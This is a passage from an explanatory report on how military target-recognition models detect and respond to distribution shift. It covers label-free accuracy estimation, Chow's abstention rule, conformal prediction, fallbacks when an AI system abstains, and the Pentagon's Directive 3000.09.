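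All these delays apply when a correct answer arrives with every case. Without those answers, only the test on inputs can run, and it cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. While reviewing the theory with the AI model Claude Opus 5, the researchers also found that one theorem lacked a necessary assumption and had to correct it, though this did not affect the experiments.

Larger drops in accuracy are easier to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay for its test shrinks as the increase in error grows. The test should therefore detect a fall from 90% accuracy to 30% much sooner than a fall from 90% to 80%.

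### Estimating accuracy without labels

A commander may want to know how accurate a model is now, as well as whether conditions have changed. The model's average confidence is an unreliable estimate of accuracy because confidence tends to be too high after a move. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called average thresholded confidence. If a model is wrong on 10% of home images, engineers find the confidence level that 10% of those images fall below, say 0.7. If 35% of images abroad fall below 0.7, the estimated accuracy there is 65%.

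On the satellite images from Functional Map of the World, this estimate was off by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 12.8 for average confidence. It did much worse on four collections in which the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, with average errors ranging from 7 to 18 points. The same problem would arise if a vehicle detector were trained on only Russian models for its class "tank" and then used on Chinese ones.

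Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used agreement between networks instead. They compared many pairs of networks and recorded how often each pair gave the same answer at home and abroad. On many datasets, these points fell close to a straight line after a standard transformation, Φ⁻¹, which converts percentages into positions on a bell curve:

Φ⁻¹(agreement abroad) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement at home) + b

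Accuracy at home and abroad lay close to nearly the same line. Engineers can therefore find *a* and *b* from unlabeled images and use them to estimate a network's accuracy abroad from its accuracy at home.

For the satellite images, *a* was 0.954 and *b* was −0.121. The DenseNet that Koh and colleagues tested scored 59.7% on the older images, so the line predicts 54.5% on the newer ones, close to the actual 53.0%. But a good overall estimate can hide a failure in one region, such as the network's failure in Africa, so engineers would need a separate estimate for each region.

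A refined version of the method was off by an average of 1.3 percentage points on the satellite images, but by about 5 on tissue slides from new hospitals and pictures from new wildlife cameras. For the slides and wildlife pictures, the agreement points did not form a clear line. Engineers can check for a clear line without labels, which gives them some warning when the method is unreliable. They also don't need to train dozens of networks, because Baek and colleagues got fairly good estimates from copies of one network saved at different stages of training.

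Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate each class separately in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, because overconfidence is often worse when some classes are much rarer than others. A dataset with a thousand cars for every missile launcher is an extreme example of this imbalance.

### Why no estimate works for every shift

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabeled images without assumptions about the model or the shift, because the same images can have different correct labels.

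Suppose half the vehicles at home are tanks and half are trucks, and a classifier answers "tank" whenever it sees a long barrel. It sees one on 90% of tanks and, because of poles and pipes, on 30% of trucks. Its accuracy is 80%. Abroad, the share of images with an apparent barrel falls from 60% to 36%. At least three explanations fit:

- There are fewer tanks, but each type of vehicle looks the same as before (label shift). Tanks must then make up 10% of vehicles, and accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.
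- Fewer images show a barrel, but a barrel indicates a tank as reliably as before (covariate shift). It did so 75% of the time, and an image without one showed a truck 87.5% of the time. Accuracy is 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%.
- The second explanation is right, except that two-thirds of the apparent tanks are now dummies (concept shift). Accuracy is 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 65%.

The classifier's outputs are identical in all three cases, so no calculation based on them can show whether accuracy has risen or fallen. More images would only make the 36% figure more precise.

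Every method therefore depends on an assumption that a new theater can break. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), these methods commonly assume that only the inputs have changed and that the right answer for each input is the same. One such method reweights results from the home test to match conditions abroad. If night images make up 5% of the home test and 50% of images abroad, each night image in the home test counts ten times as much. But if the home test contains no snow images, the method has no snow results to reweight.

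| Estimate | What it assumes | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted home results | Home images cover the new conditions, and right answers have not changed | Snow, decoys |
| Correction for a new mix of classes | Each class looks the same as before | Snow, camouflage |
| Average thresholded confidence | The share of low-confidence images still matches the error rate | Confident errors, as in the 2021 Air Force test |
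| Agreement between networks | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line | Networks that make the same mistakes |
| Comparison with the training mix | The mix of classes has not changed | More or fewer tanks |

The last two rows draw on *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. It warns that networks with the same design and training data can make the same errors, so their agreement overstates accuracy. The paper's method compares a detector's outputs with the mix of labels in the training data and treats the mismatch as error. This method outperformed other label-free methods on measured radar data.

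A low accuracy estimate made without labels is a good reason to investigate, but a high one is only weak reassurance. Labeling a small number of images is often more useful than relying on such an estimate. If an analyst correctly labels 100 randomly chosen images and the model is right on 60, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from 90% without any assumption about the kind of shift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true labels with many unlabeled images, which can reduce the number of labels needed.

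### Checking position, date and altitude

Software can detect some moves before the first image arrives. An aircraft already records its position, the time, its altitude and its sensor settings, and a weather service can add cloud and snow cover. Developers can list the conditions in which they tested the model, and the software can compare each flight with the list. Shaya's check on radar angles is one example.

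Such a check would have flagged several of the failures described earlier. A distance limit would have caught the desert vehicle detector's failure half a kilometer beyond its training range. In the 2021 Air Force test, the sensor and viewing angle had both changed, and an aircraft would normally record both. Position and date alone would have shown that Ukraine in February was outside the conditions in the models' training data, which came from Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan.

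The check must cover combinations of conditions. Suppose developers record five regions, four seasons, four altitude bands and three sensors, which makes 240 combinations. Tests of 30 combinations could include every one of these conditions at least once. A check that looked at each condition separately would then approve all 240 combinations, including the 210 that nobody had tested. Koh and colleagues' satellite model failed on such a combination, newer images from Africa.

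Engineers could measure how far a flight's conditions are from the nearest tested ones, rather than refuse every untested combination, which would make the model useless in most places. Meyer and Pebesma's "area of applicability" method takes this approach for maps. Engineers would still have to choose a limit for that distance. A 500-meter difference in altitude may matter a great deal at 1 kilometer but very little at 10.

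Flight records do not show changes that the aircraft does not measure, such as new zebra stripes on a truck, a dummy launcher, a new type of vehicle or a smear on the lens. These can appear even when the region, time of year and sensor are all familiar. Position gives only a rough idea of the scene. A land-cover map can show that a drone is over woodland, which would have helped in the ATRNet-STAR tests, but not whether a particular vehicle is under the trees. An opponent can also jam or fake satellite navigation signals, so the recorded position may be wrong.

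False alarms are also likely, because a model may work well in a desert that is not on its list. Flight records and image tests complement each other because the records can show a move without waiting for images, while the images can show changes in the scene or the opponent that no instrument measures.

### DARPA's SAIL-ON and CAML programs

SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), one of two programs on related problems that DARPA started in 2019, studied how AI systems could detect and adapt to changes their developers had not anticipated. Much of the testing used games and simple simulations, including Monopoly, a version of Angry Birds and a simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Evaluators changed the rules, objects or physics partway through a series of trials and measured how soon the software detected the change and how well its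 performance recovered.

One approach to the pole-balancing task compared each movement with the one predicted by a model of the physics. When the two diverged, the software searched for a revision to the model that would explain the difference. It adapted quickly to some kinds of change. This demonstrates that software can detect a new situation and recover from it when it gets prompt feedback. A recognition model usually gets no such feedback when it labels a truck as a tank.

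CAML (Competency-Aware Machine Learning) aimed to build systems that can estimate how well they will perform a task under given conditions and explain that estimate to a person. For CAML, BAE Systems developed MindfuL, software that compares current conditions with stored experience. It is meant to report how well a system has performed in similar conditions and to recommend human control if it has performed poorly. This is similar to checking flight records, but with a success rate for each condition, so MindfuL would need test results from conditions like those in the new theater.

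Neither program appears to have published a test in which a military recognition model moved to a real new theater and detected its own loss of accuracy.

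## When to abstain and what to do next

A warning that conditions have changed is useful only if the system then does something better than answer as usual. Whether it should abstain depends on how likely its answer is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong answer would cause, and how much harm giving no answer would cause.

### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the standard solution in 1970. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.2. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, then:

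expected cost of answering = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

The model should answer when 1 − p is at most 0.2, which means when *p* is at least 80%. With other costs, the threshold is:

p ≥ 1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of an error)

If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.01 for abstaining, the model should answer only when it is at least 99% likely to be right. It should always answer if the two penalties are equal.

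In war, some errors are far worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 100 for striking a vehicle that is not a missile launcher, 5 for ignoring a real launcher, and 1 for asking an analyst. If *p* is the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, striking has an expected penalty of 100(1 − *p*) and ignoring it has an expected penalty of 5*p*. To minimize the expected penalty, software should recommend a strike only when *p* is above 99%, dismiss the vehicle when *p* is below 20%, and ask the analyst otherwise. Commanders have to choose these penalties because training data doesn't contain them.

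How much trouble abstaining causes also depends on what happens next. When Google's software rejected retinal images in Thailand, the rejections caused less trouble once specialists reviewed the images before anyone had to travel.

### Selective risk and coverage

Selective risk is the error rate on the inputs that a system answers. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers it, but also lowers coverage, the share of inputs answered. Plotting one against the other gives a risk–coverage curve, which shows what each extra refusal buys. The table gives three points on such a curve for an invented detector, at home and after a move:

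| Confidence needed to answer | Coverage at home | Selective risk at home | Coverage abroad | Selective risk abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 100% | 40% |
| 80% | 85% | 4% | 75% | 32% |
| 95% | 60% | 1% | 50% | 28% |

At home, the 80% threshold works well. Out of 1,000 images, the detector makes 34 errors and refuses 150. Counting each refusal as 0.2 errors, the total penalty is 34 + 150 × 0.2 = 64, compared with 100 if it answered everything. Abroad, the same threshold leaves 240 errors and 250 refusals, for a penalty of 290, while refusing every image would bring the penalty down to 200. An operator who watched only the coverage would see a modest drop, from 85% to 75%.

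Engineers can set a confidence threshold for abstaining that comes with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this in 2017 for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, counting an answer as right if the correct class was among its top five guesses. They guaranteed an error rate of at most 2%, with 99.9% certainty, while the network answered for nearly 60% of the images. The guarantee holds only for new images from the same distribution as the images they used to set the threshold.

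### How a move breaks the rule

Chow's rule requires the true probability of being right, but a model provides only its confidence. In the 2021 Air Force test, the program reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time. With an 80% threshold, the rule would let the program answer. The expected loss per answer would be 0.75, rather than the 0.10 implied by the reported confidence, compared with 0.2 for abstaining.

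Raising the threshold to 95% would have blocked those particular answers, but another failing model might report 99%. It is better to include the chance that the system has moved. Call this chance *q*, and suppose that answers cost 0.10 on average at home and 0.75 abroad:

expected cost of answering = (1 − q) × 0.10 + q × 0.75

This exceeds 0.2 once *q* passes 15%, so the system should stop answering well before a move is more likely than not. If only one batch in 100 comes from a new theater, the alarm that goes off on 2.8% of batches at home and 77% abroad raises the chance of a move from 1% to 22%. That is enough to justify abstaining, although most such alarms will be false. An analyst could then label a sample of the images and let the system resume if its accuracy has held up.

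### Groups that abstention helps least

Abstention can also help on average but fail on the images where the model is least accurate. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested it on five collections of images and text. One shows birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most water birds over water, so the background is a spurious cue. In all five, abstention raised average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gaps between groups. For some groups, abstaining more often made the remaining answers less accurate.

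To see why, give each answer from a two-class model a margin, which is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The size of the margin is the model's confidence. Abstaining removes the answers with margins near zero. The table assumes that each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model refuses any image with a margin between −1 and 1:

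| Group | Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | +1.5 | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| Unfamiliar | −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

In the unfamiliar group, most of the confident answers are wrong, so refusing the doubtful ones discards a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. For margins of this shape, abstention raises accuracy when the model starts above 50% and lowers it when the model starts below. A model that relies on desert dust to recognize vehicles could fall below 50%, like the unfamiliar group in this table, as soon as it is used in snow.

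Jones and colleagues also trained models to perform about equally well on all groups, and abstention then improved accuracy for every group. But the training data included those groups, and this remedy is much harder to apply to a theater with no training data.

Examples from another unfamiliar setting can still help. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested software that answers questions about a text, on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar sources. When the software abstained below a set level of its own confidence, it could answer 48% of the questions while staying 80% accurate. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the software's errors, using familiar questions and questions from a different unfamiliar source, which raised the share answered to 56%. By analogy, errors recorded in the Philippines might help a model recognize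 some of its errors in Ukraine, though the gain in this study was modest and the test used only text.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a list of possible classes in place of a single answer, with a guarantee about how often the list includes the right one. To get a 90% guarantee:

1. Take 99 labeled images that the model did not train on. For each, record the probability that the model gave to the correct class.
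2. Sort these probabilities and find the tenth lowest. Suppose it is 30%.
3. For a new image, list every class to which the model gives at least 30%.

If the new image comes from the same source as the 99, the probability the model assigns to its correct class is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the ranking. It passes the cutoff in 90 of those places. This holds for any model, however badly calibrated. The 90% guarantee is an average over possible sets of 99 images, so the true rate for any one set may be a few points higher or lower.

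An image with probabilities of 60% for tank, 35% for truck and 5% for car gets the list "tank, truck", while one with 97% for tank gets "tank" alone. A natural rule is to answer only when the list has exactly one class, but the 90% guarantee does not apply to those answers separately. If 400 of 1,000 images get a one-class list, and all of the roughly 100 failures the method allows fall among them, a quarter of the system's answers will be wrong. The guarantee also averages over classes, so the lists may nearly always include the right answer for trucks but often omit it for rare launchers. Setting a separate cutoff for each class fixes this if there are enough labeled launchers.

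After a move to a new theater, the new image no longer resembles the 99 earlier images. If the program gives 90% to the wrong missile, no other class can reach the 30% needed to make the list, so the list contains only the wrong missile.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) extended the method to covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. They weight each calibration image by how much more common such images are in the new setting:

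w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

In the earlier example, each night image counts ten times as much and each day image about half as much. The guarantee then holds again, but 1,000 calibration images weighted this way provide only about as much information as 190 unweighted ones.

The weighted method can also abstain. It treats the new image's own weight as evidence for the worst case, and when that weight exceeds 10% of the total, the list includes every class, which is effectively no answer. This is the right response to an image unlike anything in the calibration data, but it depends on knowing the weights. Engineers usually estimate them by training a classifier to tell home images from new ones. If the classifier separates desert from snow perfectly, the home desert images get weights near zero and every snow image gets a full list. An inaccurate classifier produces wrong weights, and the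 guarantee then fails without any sign of trouble.

Later methods need different information about the new setting. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) handle label shift with a method that needs an estimate of how common each class has become. *Robust Validation*, by Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, makes the lists long enough to cover every shift up to a chosen size, so someone must set a limit on how far conditions can change. A limit high enough to cover a jungle might make the lists too long to be useful.

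Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the shift but need the correct answer after every decision. Their method adjusts the permitted failure rate, α, as it goes:

new α = old α + γ × (target rate − error)

Here "error" is 1 if the last list omitted the right class and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast α changes. With a target of 10% and γ at 0.01, each failure lowers α by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. Twelve failures in a row would take α from 10% to below zero, and the list would then include every class. Over a long run, the failure rate approaches 10% even if an opponent chooses the images. But a strike system would have to make those early errors before α could adjust, and someone would have to identify them as errors.

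### Choosing a fallback

A fallback is what the system does after it abstains. None of the common ones suits every mission:

| Fallback | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | The link works and there is time | Queues, jamming, tired reviewers |
| Hold fire | Nothing urgent threatens the force | The target may escape or attack |
| Return to base | The drone has fuel and can navigate | It ends the mission, and one-way drones cannot land |
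| Look again, or switch sensor | The new view shows something different | It takes time and may expose the drone |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | The task has a simple, safe version | No simple program can identify a tank |

SeeByte's sonar missions used the fourth option, sending the drone back over ground where it predicted it would miss mines. The last option is standard in some flight systems. Lui Sha's Simplex design, described in 2001, runs a complex controller while the vehicle stays within safe limits and switches to a simple, thoroughly tested one when the vehicle nears them. American F-16 fighters carry software that takes over if it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Such a controller can keep a drone in the air and away from a border, but someone else must identify what the drone is looking at.

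Self-driving cars offer the most developed model for combining these choices. The engineering society SAE International uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and hours. When a trip cannot safely continue, the driver or the system must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop. At SAE's Level 3, the car signals the driver to take over, while at Level 4 it must reach that condition by itself. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop.

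A recognition system could follow the same pattern. Its design domain would be the list of tested conditions that software compares with flight records, and developers would set the fallback before takeoff. A Level 3 version would send doubtful images to an analyst, while a Level 4 version would also have a procedure to follow if the analyst never replied.

Fallbacks can themselves go wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safe, but here the same faulty perception that had made a fallback necessary also led the software to pull over.

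In December 2025, a power cut turned off many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo wrote afterward that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that the sudden rise in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Each request was reasonable on its own, but too many came at once. A change of theater would likewise cause many drones to ask for help at the same time.

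Stopping is also safer for a car than for most military systems. A loitering munition has to keep flying, and an air defense battery that does nothing may be hit.

### Jammed links and tired reviewers

The most commonly proposed fallback is to ask a person, but an enemy can block it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut. Relying on people also takes a lot of staff, typically three to six people for each small drone that hits a target in a Ukrainian or Russian strike mission. CSIS concludes that the US should start experimenting with more autonomy now, because Russia is already learning from using it.

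Losing its link makes it harder for a drone to abstain, but does not make its guesses more accurate. If 100 drones lose their links and each attacks its best guess using a model that is 25% accurate, about 75 will be wasted or hit something they should not. A drone can hold fire without a link. It can also return to base if it can navigate, though that can be difficult when the enemy is also jamming satellite signals. Operators can approve both responses before launch, when they have time to consider them.

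Even when the link works, the person at the other end may add little. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Even the least experienced group rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, that group rated 20% correctly and the most experienced group 45%. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage search by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), they missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when one bag in 100 did.

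One partial remedy is to have the reviewer label the image before seeing the model's answer. Another is to test reviewers with known targets, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray stream to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. A military could do the same. The workload also has to be realistic. Suppose the software examines 2,000 objects an hour and a reviewer spends 10 seconds on each refusal, or 360 an hour. One reviewer is enough if the software refuses 15% of the objects at home, but a 60% refusal rate abroad requires four.

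People can also be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. The reports agreed, but they may not have been independent, since soldiers told to expect the enemy are more likely to see them. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He nevertheless opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where he thinks the difficulty is judgment rather than a shortage of data. His case supports the narrower point that reviewers help most when they have information the system lacks.

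### Missed targets and forced abstention

Abstaining can also get people killed, for example if a battery ignores an incoming missile because the classifier is unsure. Chow's rule can take this into account. Suppose a missed missile has a loss of 1 and a wasted interceptor a loss of 0.05. Firing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real missile exceeds about 5%, and there is little reason ever to abstain. But if the other possibility is a friendly aircraft, a false alarm may be as bad as a miss, which raises the threshold to 50%. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that its system had classified as a missile, killing both crew members.

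Urgency can justify a lower confidence threshold for identifying a target, but the system still has to estimate correctly the probability that its identification is right. A force that lowers the threshold in an unfamiliar theater accepts more errors when it is least able to predict how many there will be. Software can sometimes avoid the choice between abstaining and risking a wrong identification by separating detection from identification, so that it warns a crew that something is approaching without identifying it.

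An opponent who understands the system may try to make it abstain. Zebra stripes don't have to make a truck look like a bush if they can make the software refuse the image and nobody looks at it afterward. At first sight abstention still limits the damage, because an attack that would have caused an error costing 1 now causes a refusal costing 0.2. That figure assumes that someone deals with the refusal. If the opponent provokes 500 refusals an hour and the reviewers can handle 100, and each unexamined image costs as much as an error, the average cost is:

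(100 × 0.2 + 400 × 1) / 500 = 0.84

This is worse than the 0.75 cost of letting the failing model answer.

The defense against forced abstention is to make sure that refusing to classify an object never means letting it pass. Software can keep tracking an object it cannot name, send a second sensor, and put the most important refusals first in the review queue. Refusals also provide information. For example, twenty unidentified objects moving along a supply route at the same speed are probably a convoy, whatever is painted on them. Decoys can still occupy reviewers and sensors, so an opponent with enough of them will get something through. There appear to be no public measurements of forced abstention in combat.

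### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version of Directive 3000.09, contains a rule much like a minimal risk condition. A weapon must complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from an operator before continuing. The directive also requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. A test set of unpainted trucks in the open would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

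A weapon can follow this rule only if it can detect that it has reached a limit. Time and position are fairly easy to measure. Snow would trigger the rule only if someone had listed it as a limit and given the weapon a way to detect it. The directive sets no minimum accuracy and does not specifically require a weapon to detect unfamiliar images, so a weapon that misidentified a target with high confidence might continue the engagement if it was on time and inside its permitted area.

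Other provisions deal with a change of theater more directly:

- An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its intended environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval.
- Before fielding, officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and the way the weapon is used.
- Tests must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data.

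The directive does not define "substantially", so officials must decide whether a move from desert to snow qualifies. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, do not need the senior review. Neither do some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, which is when a force is most likely to be entering a new theater.

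The directive's glossary addresses the objection about missed targets. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as never engaging. Chow's rule involves the same tradeoff, but the directive leaves others to decide how much weight to give each kind of failure.

The directive only partly covers software such as Maven's, which marks objects for people to assess. It applies to weapon systems that use autonomy to identify targets and point them out to operators, but not to non-weapon systems. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if it runs on a command network rather than in a munition.

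On June 5, 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and to review it every year (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that troops and allies would be in danger if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026) argued for a narrower revision in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No new version appears to have been published since, so the January 2023 text seems to remain in force.

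The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions." This goal is more ambitious than stopping at the edge of a design domain, and recognition models fell far short of it in the radar tests in new scenes. The memorandum also calls for controllability, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to what abstention can provide. It gave the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

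The 2023 directive makes the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for overseeing standards for realistic testing, evaluating whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and setting rules for collecting data after a weapon enters service. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. It is unclear whether the office has since regained any of those posts.
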